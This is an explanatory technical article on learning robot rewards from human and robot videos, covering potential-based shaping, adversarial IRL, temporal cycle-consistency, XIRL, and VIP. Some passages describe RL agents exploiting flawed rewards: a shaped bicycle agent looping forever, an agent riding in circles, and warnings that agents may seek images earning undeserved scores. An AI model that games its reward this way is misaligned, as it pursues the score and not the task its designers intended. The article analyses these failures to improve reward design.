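# Cross-embodiment reward learning from human and robot video demonstrations

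## Why learn a reward from video, and what a change of body does to it

Cross-embodiment reward learning uses videos of people or robots doing a task to learn a rule for scoring attempts at that task, then uses the score to train a robot with a different body. For example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper might have to learn from a video of a person sweeping three objects across a table into a marked zone. The person can gather all three objects with the side of one hand, but the gripper will probably have to move them one at a time. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) built a simulated, two-dimensional version of this task, in which sticks of three lengths take the place of the person.

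An agent's embodiment is its body: its shape, its joints, its end-effector (the part that touches objects) and the actions it can take. At each step, the agent observes a state, here the positions of the objects and its own body, and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns a policy that maximizes their total through trial and error.

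Someone has to supply the reward function, which is easy in the simulated sweeping task because the program knows where every object is. Zakka and colleagues defined the true reward there as the fraction of objects inside the zone at the end. A robot working at a real table isn't given these positions. A reward that arrives only at the end is also a poor training signal because, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, it gives no information on whether the current behaviour advances the task, does nothing or undoes earlier work.

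*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) traces the case for IRL to the same early work, which considered a reward function "the most succinct, robust, transferable definition of a task". If that is right, a reward learned from one body's behaviour should be usable to train another.

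### Why the robot cannot copy the actions

Copying the demonstrator's actions would be more direct than learning a reward, and most robots learn this way when a person steers them by remote control and the system records every command. Video contains no such record. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that images alone cannot fully determine the forces and contacts a robot needs to reproduce.

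Even a complete record of the demonstrator's actions would not fit the new body. In the simulated task, every agent can turn and move forwards or backwards, but the gripper can also open and close its fingers, and the sticks have no corresponding action. *Robot See, Robot Do* (Zakka and Zeng, 2022) gives a physical example in which a hand moves several pens to another container together, while a two-fingered gripper moves them one at a time. The pens end up in the same place, but there is no sensible way to pair the hand's movements with the gripper's.

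Some methods try to recover actions from video by estimating the pose of the hand in each frame and converting its path into robot motion, a step known as retargeting. Wang and colleagues note that a robot following a path within its joint limits can still lose contact with an object or let it slip, because the video shows neither force nor friction. Learning a reward avoids retargeting. The reward estimates how far the task has advanced, and the robot finds its own movements. The drawback is that the robot must make many attempts, in simulation or on hardware.

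### The steps that the methods share

The methods in the following sections differ a good deal inside, but nearly all of them go through the same sequence:

1. Researchers collect videos of the task, usually successful ones, with no record of actions.
2. They train a neural network on the videos. It may be an encoder, which turns an image into a short vector (an embedding), or a scorer that outputs a number directly.
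3. While the new robot practises, the network receives its camera images and yields a number for each frame. This is often a progress score, meant to express how far the task has advanced. With an encoder, the number may come from the distance between the current embedding and that of a finished task, as in XIRL.
4. An RL algorithm uses these numbers as reward, or as part of it, and trains a policy for the new body.

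The network usually stays fixed during the last two steps. Transfer is cross-embodiment when the body in step 4 differs from the bodies in step 1.

In the classification by Zhang and colleagues, the reward network may take as input one image, a recent stretch of video or a pair of states to compare, and the goal may be given as a sentence, an image or a whole demonstration. The network may output a score for a state, a change between two states or only a ranking. A ranking must be converted before an RL algorithm can use it, and changes between states usually have to be added up over time to show total progress.

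### Adding a score without changing the goal

A progress score can be the entire reward, or it can be a bonus on top of a reward for finishing the task. Bonuses have long been used in RL because they speed up learning, but they can also ruin it. Klassen (2016), in the course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per move and gaining 100 at the goal. A designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains a point. Without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a learning agent, rewarded for driving towards a goal and not penalised for driving away, rode in circles around its starting point.

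Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent the discounted change in potential at each step:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. By the potential-based shaping theorem, the original reward R and the shaped reward R + F have the same optimal policies for any choice of Φ.

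This is because the potentials cancel when the discounted bonuses are summed along a path. Each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so over an endless run with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no later choice can change it. In the bicycle example, a potential that rises by 3 per position adds 3 for a move forward and subtracts 3 for the return, so the loop's total reward is negative again. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change can lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the problem.

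Klassen's slides also give the optimal value function as a good potential. This function is the total future reward an agent can expect from a state if it acts as well as possible. A progress score is a plausible substitute, since states closer to completion tend to have higher value. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses such a score as the potential. Its model estimates progress between 0 and 1 from an instruction, a starting image and a short visual history.

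The guarantee preserves only the optimum of the underlying reward, a limit that matters for much of the later work. Without an underlying reward, all policies tie. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the score itself as the reward at every step, as XIRL does with negative distance to the goal, so their results depend on the score being right.

### How a reward can absorb the demonstrator's body

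By the shaping theorem, adding the discounted change of any potential to a reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. This is a problem for IRL, because observing optimal behaviour then cannot reveal which potential the inferred reward contains. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) worked out what this means when the dynamics change, so that the same action in the same state leads to a different state. A new body usually changes the dynamics in this way.

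Suppose that the inferred reward depends on states and actions, and that in the demonstrator's world action a in state s always leads to the state T(s, a). The following reward explains the demonstrations as well as the true reward r does:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The T in this formula describes the demonstrator's dynamics. In the sweeping task, a long stick that drives forward from behind three objects moves all three closer to the zone, so r̂ may attach a large bonus to driving forward from there. A short stick in the same position moves only one object but gets the same bonus. The bonus no longer equals the change in potential that the short stick causes, so the shaping theorem no longer applies, and the best policy under r̂ may be a bad way to sweep. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. The problem comes from tying the bonus to the action.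 A bonus computed from the state that the new body actually reaches would be harmless, since the shaping theorem holds for any dynamics.

Their remedy is a reward that depends only on the current state. A state can usually lead to several next states with different potentials, so a single number for the current state cannot match the bonus for all of them unless the potential is constant. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, and IRL finds a state-only reward that yields the optimal policy under the original dynamics, then the two rewards differ only by a constant, so the learned reward is valid under all dynamics. The proof requires that, under the original dynamics, every two states be linked by a chain in which each consecutive pair shares a predecessor. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises this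 condition as too restrictive and hard to verify, and replaces it with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix that should hold in large problems.

The algorithm, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, while training the learner to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. The classifier contains the sum of a state-only reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s). The shaping term can absorb the demonstrator's value function, and g is the part to reuse. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the dynamics must also be deterministic for g to match the true reward up to a constant.

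Fu and colleagues tested transfer in simulation. In a maze, the demonstrator had to pass a wall on the left, and in the test the way round was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently; rewards that depended on actions led the agent along the old, blocked route. The second test was closer to a change of embodiment. The demonstrations came from a four-legged "ant", and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The state-only reward still worked for the damaged ant, which learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. Its mean score over five runs was 130.3, less than half the 315.5 of a policy trained on the true reward but well above the −58.8 of one copied from the intact ant.

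*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how demonstrators act on their rewards, behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to guarantee the right optimal policies under new dynamics. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024), a single expert suffices only for transfer to local changes in dynamics, but two experts whose dynamics differ enough can suffice for transfer to any new dynamics. This is some encouragement for training on videos of several bodies, but the result is fragile. In one of the paper's examples, the experts are only approximately optimal, and the recovered reward is the true one with its sign reversed, so it performs very badly under new dynamics.

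### When the state is an image

Mattson and colleagues note that AIRL worked with low-dimensional states, not video. A reward learned from video frames has to be state-only because the frames come without action labels. But the frames also show the body, which brings back the problem that the state-only form was meant to solve.

Fu and colleagues compare two worlds that have the same states and differ only in dynamics. A set of stick videos contains no images of a gripper, so their proof does not constrain the score a gripper image receives. Even for a single body, demonstrations do not fully determine the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with fixed dynamics, a reward can be identified only up to potential shaping and changes in cases that the optimal policy never visits. Almost every image of a robot with a new body is such a case, so its score depends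 on how the network generalises. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on this generalisation, especially because their videos contain only successes.

The network may also have learned to score the wrong part of the image. In a successful sweeping video, the stick and the objects move towards the zone together, so the stick's position predicts progress nearly as well as the objects' positions do, even though the true reward does not depend on the stick. One response is to erase the body from the image, but *Look Ma, No Hands!* (2023) points out that painting out the human hand also removes the useful information in its motion.

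A score can depend on the demonstrator's dynamics even if it ignores the body's appearance. Suppose the score measures progress as the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed. When three objects are lined up in front of the zone, a long stick that needs one push is almost finished, while a gripper that needs three trips is at an early stage. The correct score for the same arrangement therefore depends on the body. Using the wrong body's score as a potential may slow learning but doesn't change which policies are optimal, whereas using it as the reward can change them.

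A single image does not always determine the state. A gripper that holds an object firmly can look like one that barely touches it. Wang and colleagues warn that visually similar states in different bodies or scenes may differ in whether the task is complete.

### What differs between the video and the robot

The body is one difference among three, and the others can spoil a reward with no change of body at all.

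- **Body.** Shape, end-effector and available actions change. This alters both the dynamics and what the camera sees.
- **Appearance and viewpoint.** Lighting, background and objects differ, and a camera on a person's head sees a task from another angle than a camera on a robot. Such a difference in appearance between the training videos and the scenes of use is called domain shift.
- **Speed and strategy.** In the sweeping demonstrations of Zakka and colleagues the gripper takes on average 2.3 times as long as the long stick. It also covers more of the scene, because it often has to deal with the objects separately. A reward that compares the robot with the demonstrator second by second would penalise it for being a gripper.

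Moving from human video to a real robot normally brings all three changes at once, so when the reward fails it is hard to tell which one was responsible. The cause is easier to identify in the simulated sweeping task, where the agents differ in shape, speed and strategy but share the same simple scene. A reward that transfers from the sticks to the gripper works with a new body and a slower way of working, but it has not been tested with a new camera or a cluttered kitchen.

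## Aligning videos in time: temporal cycle-consistency and XIRL

In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) trained a real robot arm to pour by comparing its attempts, frame by frame, with one video of a person pouring. They trained an encoder to turn each image into an embedding of 32 numbers, and based the reward on distances between these embeddings. Comparing raw pixels would have been useless because the person and the robot look different and were filmed from different positions.

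They filmed the training scenes with two cameras at once. Each training example has three frames: an anchor, a positive that the other camera took at the same instant, and a negative from another moment of the same recording. The encoder f should satisfy

‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + m < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

where m is a fixed margin. Two views of one instant can look very different, while two neighbouring moments look almost the same. To meet the condition, the encoder has to ignore the viewpoint and pick up what changes over time, such as the tilt of the bottle or the amount of liquid in the cup.

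During practice, the robot's camera image at step t has the embedding w_t, and frame t of the human video has the embedding v_t. The reward is

R = −a‖w_t − v_t‖² − b√(c + ‖w_t − v_t‖²)

with constants a, b and c. Far from the demonstration, the squared term gives the stronger signal. Close to it, the square root takes over and keeps the signal strong enough for precise movements.

A KUKA arm with seven joints learned to pour beads consistently after ten rounds of ten attempts. It failed with three other encoders: a single-camera version of the same method, a network trained to detect shuffled frames, and a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. However, about 20 of the 60 minutes of footage used to train the successful encoder showed robot arms handling cups, and Sermanet and colleagues found these clips important for matching human and robot pouring.

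The reward compares step t with frame t, so it works only if the robot keeps pace with the person. In Zakka and colleagues' sweeping task, a gripper following an average long-stick video would have to finish by step 48, but at its usual pace it would be 43% of the way through by then. Slowing the video to less than half speed would not solve the problem, because the video may show a single push that clears all three blocks and so have no frame that matches a gripper going back for its second block. Frame numbers are also a poor guide when the parts of a task can be done in any order.

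### Temporal cycle-consistency, step by step

*Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) trained an encoder using only pairs of videos of the same action. Temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) doesn't require a second camera or labels showing which frames correspond, and the videos can run at different speeds.

Suppose a frame in video A shows liquid starting to leave the bottle. The closest frame in video B should show the same event, and the frame in A closest to that one should be the original frame. A frame that returns to itself in this way is cycle-consistent. Gradient-based training needs quantities that change smoothly, but the choice of a single closest frame changes abruptly, so TCC replaces each choice with a weighted average.

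Let a₁, …, a_N be the embeddings of the frames in A, and b₁, …, b_M those of the frames in B. For frame i of A, the calculation has four steps:

1. **Soft nearest neighbour.** Give each frame j of B the weight α_j = exp(−‖a_i − b_j‖²), divided by the sum of these terms over all frames of B. The soft neighbour is the weighted average ṽ = Σ α_j b_j.
2. **Cycling back.** Give each frame k of A the weight β_k = exp(−‖ṽ − a_k‖²), divided by the sum over all frames of A. These weights are the probabilities of returning to each frame.
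3. **Expected index.** Compute the average frame number to which the cycle returns, μ = Σ β_k k.
4. **Squared error.** The loss for this frame is (μ − i)².

Training changes the encoder so that the average loss falls over many frames and many pairs of videos.

Suppose an object moves from position 0 to position 4 and the encoder outputs its position, so each embedding is one number. Video A has embeddings 0, 2, 4 and video B has 0, 1, 2, 4. Frame 2 of A has embedding 2, and its squared distances to the frames of B are 4, 1, 0 and 4. The weights are therefore about 0.01, 0.26, 0.71 and 0.01, which gives a soft neighbour of 1.74. Among the embeddings of A, this value is much closer to 2 than to 0 or 4, so frame 2 gets 94% of the weight when matching back to A. The expected index is 1.96 and the loss is about 0.002.

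An encoder that maps every image to the same point does much worse. All frames of A get equal weight on the way back, so the expected index is always 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The loss is 1 for frames 1 and 3, and 0 for frame 2 only because its index happens to equal that average.

### What a low loss does not guarantee

TCC penalises an encoder that ignores the video, but it does not penalise one that ignores the task. Imagine an encoder that reads only the fraction of the video that has elapsed, multiplied by 4 to give the same range. Its embeddings are 0, 2, 4 for A and 0, 1.33, 2.67, 4 for B. By the third frame of B, two thirds of the video has elapsed but the object is only halfway. This encoder therefore matches frames that show different states, and its loss is still slightly lower than that of the encoder that tracks the object:

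| What the encoder outputs | Loss, frame 1 | Loss, frame 2 | Loss, frame 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position of the object | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| The same value for every image | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of the video elapsed | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.0015 |

A single image does not normally show how much time has passed, so the encoder would need to track time from something visible that advances steadily. In the sweeping task, the agent starts below the blocks and the zone is at the top, so the agent's position could roughly indicate elapsed time.

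Kendall's tau, a common test of alignment, would not expose the problem. For each pair of frames in one video, it finds their nearest neighbours in the other video and checks whether they come in the same order. The score is 1 if every pair keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. An encoder that encodes only elapsed time would score close to 1 whatever happens to the object, because it matches later frames with later frames.

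A low loss also doesn't mean that embeddings move steadily towards the goal. If every video has the embeddings 2, 9, 4, each frame returns almost exactly to itself and the loss is near zero, yet the middle frame is farther from the final one than the first frame is. Dwibedi and colleagues showed that their embeddings contain information about progress, but they extracted it by fitting a linear model to labelled videos. XIRL additionally assumes that plain distance to the goal measures progress.

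The form of the loss matters too. With the plain squared error, a guess spread evenly around the right frame counts as perfect, as frame 2 of the constant encoder shows. Dwibedi and colleagues prefer a loss that also takes the spread σ into account:

(i − μ)²/σ² + λ log σ

Here λ sets the weight of the second term, which favours a narrow spread. On videos of people pouring, this version reached a Kendall's tau of 0.85, against 0.61 for the plain squared error. Zakka and colleagues nevertheless used the plain squared error in XIRL. It is uncertain whether the version with the second term would have given a better reward, because Kendall's tau measures alignment rather than reward quality.

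Other alignment losses also have shortcuts. *Learning by Aligning Videos in Time* (2021) found that minimising the cost of aligning two whole videos can lead to trivial solutions. It adds a term that keeps frames close in the embedding if they are close in time and pushes distant frames apart. This term discourages an encoder from giving every image the same embedding, but an encoder that reads elapsed time would satisfy it very well.

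### The XIRL reward

In XIRL, Zakka and colleagues apply TCC to a pool of videos showing different bodies. The videos are not labelled by body, so a training pair may show two sticks of different lengths or two attempts by the same stick. The encoder φ is a ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. It takes one image at a time and, for the sweeping task, outputs 32 numbers.

After training, the researchers freeze the encoder and take the mean embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations. This mean, g, represents the finished task. The reward in state s is

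r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

The scale κ is the average distance between the first frames and g. Scaling by κ keeps the rewards in a range that suits RL. In the one-dimensional example, g is 4 and the first frame is at a squared distance of 16. If κ is 16, the three frames of A have rewards of −1, −0.25 and 0.

This formula contains no frame number, so a slow gripper gets the same reward for a given image as a fast one. It also needs no reference video during reinforcement learning. The reward is negative at every step until the agent reaches the goal, which encourages the agent to finish quickly but not to match the demonstrator's timing.

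Because g is an average of embeddings, it is a sensible target only if the final frames of different bodies have similar embeddings. If the encoder maps a gripper beside a finished heap and a stick beside the same heap to distant points, the gripper is still penalized after it completes the task. TCC reduces this risk by pulling the embeddings of corresponding frames together, but it does so directly only for bodies in the training videos.

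### The X-MAGICAL experiments

The sweeping task is part of X-MAGICAL, a benchmark that Zakka and colleagues built on MAGICAL, an earlier imitation learning benchmark. A camera shows the scene from directly above, and the starting positions of the agent and the blocks vary between attempts.

The demonstrators were RL agents. For each body, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward, recorded its attempts and discarded the failures until they had 1,000 successful videos. This method is convenient, but it works only where the true reward is already available.

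| Body | Mean demonstration length, steps | Limit per attempt, steps | Practice steps for the policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long stick | 48.0 | 50 | 75,000 |
| Medium stick | 59.9 | 100 | 225,000 |
| Short stick | 81.7 | 100 | 500,000 |
| Gripper | 110.8 | 100 | 500,000 |

In the main experiment, Zakka and colleagues held out one body at a time. To test the gripper, for example, they trained the encoder on videos of the three sticks, then used its reward to train a gripper policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used RL algorithm. They did this for each of the four bodies, with five random seeds per body, and evaluated each policy over 50 episodes. They also ran an easier version in which the agent's own body appeared in the videos.

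The competing rewards were:

- **ImageNet features.** The distance to the goal in the embedding of a network that had never trained on the sweeping videos. The researchers used this comparison only in the easier version.
- **Goal classifier.** The estimated probability that an image is the last frame of a successful video.
- **LIFS.** An earlier method that learns features common to several bodies. It pairs frames by time and so assumes that all bodies work at the same rate.
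- **TCN.** A time-contrastive encoder trained on single-camera video, with XIRL's distance to the goal as the reward.

XIRL needed fewer practice steps than these alternatives, whether or not the videos showed the agent's own body. Zakka and Zeng report a gain of roughly 2 to 4 times for new bodies in general. For agents trained on videos of their own bodies, they report the same range only for the short stick and the gripper, and only against some of the alternatives.

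The comparison with TCN isolates the effect of the encoder because both methods used the same kind of reward. It does not test the version of TCN that taught the KUKA arm to pour, which used two cameras and a reward tied to frame numbers. The single-camera version had already failed at pouring.

The four tests also differ in difficulty. The medium stick's length falls between those of the long and short sticks, so an encoder trained on both has already seen similar shapes. The gripper is a greater change because its shape and actions are both new. However, the short stick, which is among the demonstrators used to train the encoder for the gripper test, often moves the blocks one at a time, as the gripper does. The experiment therefore shows transfer to a new shape more clearly than transfer to a new strategy.

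Zakka and colleagues also tested whether a modern image-training method would work as well as XIRL. They used SimCLR, which trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of one image and different embeddings to other images, without using time. SimCLR trained only on the sweeping videos produced a poor reward. A version trained on ImageNet did much better with the long stick, the easiest body, but both versions did poorly with the medium stick, where XIRL worked well. The researchers did not report this test for the short stick or the gripper. For the two bodies they reported, comparing videos in time seems to add something that image similarity alone does not.

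More surprisingly, XIRL needed no more practice steps than the true reward, whether or not the agent's own body was in the videos. The true reward stays at 0 until a block reaches the zone, whereas XIRL gives a different number for nearly every image, so it guides the agent from the start. The result therefore doesn't show that the learned score describes the task better than the true reward. A fairer test of its accuracy would compare XIRL with a hand-written reward that gives guidance equally often, such as one based on the total distance of the blocks from the zone.

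Only the reward came from images. The policy received exact state information that a real robot would lack: the agent's position and orientation, each block's position, and each block's distance to the agent and to the zone. The experiment shows that a reward from pixels can guide learning for a new body when the policy is given this information, but not that a policy could learn from the same pixels.

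### From human videos to a simulated arm

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on real footage using State Pusher, a task in which a simulated Sawyer arm pushes a puck to a target. They took the task and the human videos from *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) and compared XIRL with that paper's method, RLV.

RLV does not learn a reward function. It adds human video to the robot's own practice data and fills in the missing actions and rewards as follows:

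1. A network learns from the robot's practice to predict which action leads from one image to the next. RLV then applies it to pairs of video frames, and the result is an estimated action for the robot's body.
2. The last step of each video gets a large reward, 10 in the pushing tasks, and every other step gets 0.
3. A second network learns to tell features of human images from features of robot images, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The action predictor uses these shared features.
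4. SAC learns from the robot's practice and the completed videos together.

In RLV, the robot still receives the environment's reward during practice. In State Pusher, this reward is 1 when the puck is within three centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise. RLV therefore needs a way to detect success, whereas XIRL's reward comes entirely from the encoder.

Zakka and colleagues trained one XIRL encoder on five simulator demonstrations that an operator steered by remote control, and another only on the real human videos. With either encoder, the arm could learn with less practice than with RLV or with the environment's reward alone. According to Zakka and Zeng, the encoder trained on human videos let the arm reach 80% of the total performance roughly 85% faster than RLV.

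This is good evidence that a score learned from videos of human hands can train a simulated arm, but weak evidence that XIRL is better than RLV. XIRL took the RLV curve directly from the earlier publication, which used a different implementation of SAC. Schmeckpeper and colleagues also used no human videos in their State Pusher experiments, only recorded states from a policy they had trained in simulation. Their experiments with human videos used other tasks, pushing from camera images and opening a drawer, where RLV needed about half as many practice steps as SAC alone.

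Zakka and colleagues also present XIRL as an improvement over RLV, which they say requires people to match human frames with robot frames by hand. The claim about RLV is wrong, but the error came from the original RLV paper, which claimed to use matched frames. Schmeckpeper and colleagues later found that a bug had kept their code from using them, and they state in the revised version that RLV does not need matched frames and that all the original experiments ran without them.

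The task does little to test XIRL's ability to handle different strategies. A hand and a robot arm can push a single puck along much the same path, so the main difficulty is probably the change in appearance.

To cover more varied bodies, Zakka and colleagues recorded X-REAL, a set of 93 real videos in which someone moves five pens into one cup and then into another. The nine end-effectors include a bare hand, two fingers, ski gloves, kitchen tongs, tweezers and clamps. The task took an average of 10.8 seconds with a five-fingered hand and 38.1 seconds with the clamps.

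The researchers trained an encoder on all nine and plotted its reward on videos outside the training set. When a reaching tool dropped the pens beside the second cup, the reward ended low. When a hand left the pens in the first cup, the reward reached roughly half the value of a complete success. The encoder had learned to distinguish some failures, although it was trained to align demonstrations of a completed task. But these are individual examples, and their end-effectors had appeared in the training videos. The researchers did not use X-REAL to train a policy, so the results don't show whether an RL agent would find images that earn an undeserved reward.

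### Alignment after XIRL

XIRL left three practical problems unsolved. Its policies relied on exact coordinates in simulation, its encoder was trained only on successful demonstrations, and no policy ran on a real robot. Zakka and colleagues attribute the lack of a robot experiment to the COVID-19 pandemic. Mattson and colleagues later studied demonstrations of mixed quality, and other researchers studied changes in the visual scene. Work on alignment itself has mostly addressed speed, repetition and real footage.

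*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns how far apart two frames are in time instead of searching for matching frames. The experiments include three simulated manipulation tasks from Meta-World that the researchers also recreated in the real world. For each task, they filmed 20 human demonstrations with a fixed camera and 20 with changing viewpoints. Rewards learned from only the human videos or only a single simulated demonstration led to low success rates, but a reward learned from both raised success substantially.

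The single demonstration came from the environment in which the robot would practise, so it showed the encoder both the new body and the new scene, and it is unclear from the result which of these was missing from the human videos. The result suggests that the success of human-only videos on State Pusher may not extend to other tasks, although the two methods learn their rewards differently.

Liu and Song (2026), in *BATCH*, returned to cycle-consistency and tested it on real videos of people and robots, using an extension of TCC that can handle repetition. Standard TCC has trouble with repetition because it averages over all possible matches. Suppose two videos both have embeddings 0, 4, 0, 4, as they might when a robot does the same thing twice. The first frame matches frames 1 and 3 equally well, so its expected return index is 2 and its loss is 1, although the encoder has recognised the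 state correctly. The extension keeps several matches separate and follows each one back. It also learns to give less weight to frames that have no counterpart in the other video, such as irrelevant parts of a human recording.

After training the encoder, Liu and Song match robot clips to human clips with dynamic time warping. It finds the closest match between two sequences while keeping both in order, and allows either one to slow down or speed up. They tested it on two tasks. People work about twice as fast as the robot when repeatedly putting an object into a container, and 3.4 times as fast when placing a cup on a saucer.

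People had labelled the phases of each task in the test videos. The following figures give the percentage of matched frames that belonged to the same phase, for human videos from the robot's own setting and from other scenes:

| Matching method | Container, same setting | Container, other scenes | Cup, same setting | Cup, other scenes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cycle-consistency with time warping | 69.0 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
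| Cycle-consistency without time warping | 61.8 | 24.7 | 61.9 | 70.8 |
| General image features with time warping | 39.4 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 22.1 |
| Fraction of the video elapsed | 34.9 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 |

The last row shows how well an encoder would score if it used only elapsed time. This baseline does badly on the container task, which is understandable because the task repeats itself. On the cup task it also does badly in the robot's own setting, but in other scenes it matches 60.4% of frames correctly, not far below the 71.7% of the best purely visual method. How much an encoder can gain from using elapsed time therefore depends on the videos. A good alignment score is more informative when the same test includes this time-only baseline.

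Even the best visual method puts between 28% and 42% of the frames in the wrong phase. Errors of this size may be tolerable in training data, where good matches can outweigh bad ones. They are more worrying in a reward, because an RL agent seeks the highest score and may learn behavior that scores well only because of the errors.

Liu and Song use the matches as training data and learn no reward. Their model trains on matched human and robot clips and predicts both future video and robot actions. An additional objective trains it to generate robot video from the matching human clip. On real robots in unfamiliar settings, adding this objective improved performance by an average of 45% over training on human and robot data without it. When they kept the objective but paired the clips at random, performance fell on both tasks. The alignment therefore helped, but the 45% does not measure its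 effect alone.

Their method still assumes that people and robots go through the same phases. Liu and Song expect it to struggle when the strategies or the order of actions differ substantially, the difficulty that the gripper and long stick were meant to represent. It also needs demonstrations from the robot that will do the task.

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses alignment to let a robot follow a new human video without further training. Earlier systems of this kind learned to predict what the robot would do a fixed number of steps ahead, whatever the pace of the video, a problem similar to the frame-number problem in time-contrastive networks. HOST places the video and the robot's movements on a common scale of task progress, and the robot learns to predict the state that corresponds to the next part of the video. During use, the robot estimates its progress through the task,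 predicts what its own cameras should show next, and chooses actions to reach that state.

Given one human video per task, HOST averaged a 62% success rate on new tasks with a real two-armed robot. The best competing system that also received a human video scored 43 percentage points lower, and a system fine-tuned on 50 robot demonstrations per task reached 56%. But HOST had first trained on 193,462 robot trajectories and 5,847 human videos, so a single video was enough only for a robot whose body was already well represented in the training data.

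Chen and colleagues avoid RL because rewards for physical robots are hard to design and trial and error is slow. Their method and Liu and Song's apply alignment to real robots by training directly on actions instead of using a learned reward, and both require data from the robot's own body. XIRL's reward needs no such data, but the policies successfully trained with it were all in simulation.

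## Learning distance to a goal image: value-implicit pre-training

XIRL needs a new set of successful videos for each task. *VIP* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) instead trained one encoder on everyday footage of people and kept it fixed for every robot task. The user specifies a task with a goal image showing the finished result, and the robot earns reward as its camera image gets closer to the goal image in the embedding space.

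VIP stands for value-implicit pre-training. "Pre-training" means that the encoder is trained before anyone has chosen a robot or a task. The value function is "implicit" because no separate network computes it. Instead, the value of an image is the negative of the distance between its embedding and the goal image's embedding.

### Removing the actions

In a clip of someone opening a cupboard, Ma and colleagues treat the last frame as the goal. They give every earlier frame a reward of −1 and the goal a reward of 0, so the value of a frame is minus the discounted number of steps left. With their discount factor of 0.98, the value is about −9.1 ten steps before the goal and −43.4 a hundred steps before it, and it never falls below −50.

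Learning such values from a fixed set of recordings, without new attempts, is a problem for offline RL. The usual methods need to know the demonstrator's actions. Ma and colleagues avoid this by switching to the dual problem, an equivalent optimisation problem with different unknowns. Let o be a frame, o′ the next frame and o₀ the first frame of a clip. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Let D be the distribution of frames and actions in the videos, and q the distribution that some other human policy would produce. Choose q to maximise E_q[r] − KL(q‖D). The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from D, so it keeps the policy close to what people actually did.
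2. Not every q is possible. The weight on a frame must equal the share of clips that start there plus the discounted share that arrives from other frames. Attach a multiplier V(o) to this constraint for each frame. Each transition then contributes x = r(o) + γV(o′) − V(o).
3. For any x, the largest possible value of E_q[x] − KL(q‖D) is log E_D[exp(x)]. Substituting it eliminates q and leaves V as the only unknown:

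min over V of (1 − γ)E[V(o₀)] + log E_D[exp(r(o) + γV(o′) − V(o))]

The multiplier V serves as the value function. The formula contains no actions if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Pairs of consecutive frames are enough to estimate it.

Two approximations lead from here to the loss that trains the encoder. Ma and colleagues assume that the best V is minus the embedding distance, d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, where φ is the encoder and g the goal. The encoder should make the optimum above as high as possible, so they minimise its negative, and they replace −log E[exp(x)] with the larger quantity log E[exp(−x)] because it was numerically more stable. For frames before the goal, where r is −1, this gives

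L = (1 − γ)E[d(o₀)] + log E_D[exp(1 − d(o) + γd(o′))]

The first term pulls the start of the clip towards the goal. The second compares neighbouring frames, and its exponent is zero when a frame is exactly one discounted step farther from the goal than its successor. Ignoring the discount, the exponent is 0 if the distance falls from 3 to 2 between frames, and 2 if it rises from 2 to 3. The exponential penalises such backward steps heavily.

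The final loss printed in the VIP paper reverses the signs of both distances in the exponent, giving 1 + d(o) − γd(o′). With those signs, the step from 3 to 2 would increase the loss more than the step from 2 to 3, and training would favour distances that grow as the goal gets closer. The pseudocode in the same paper has the signs given here, which also follow from the derivation, so the printed formula is probably a misprint that did not affect the trained model.

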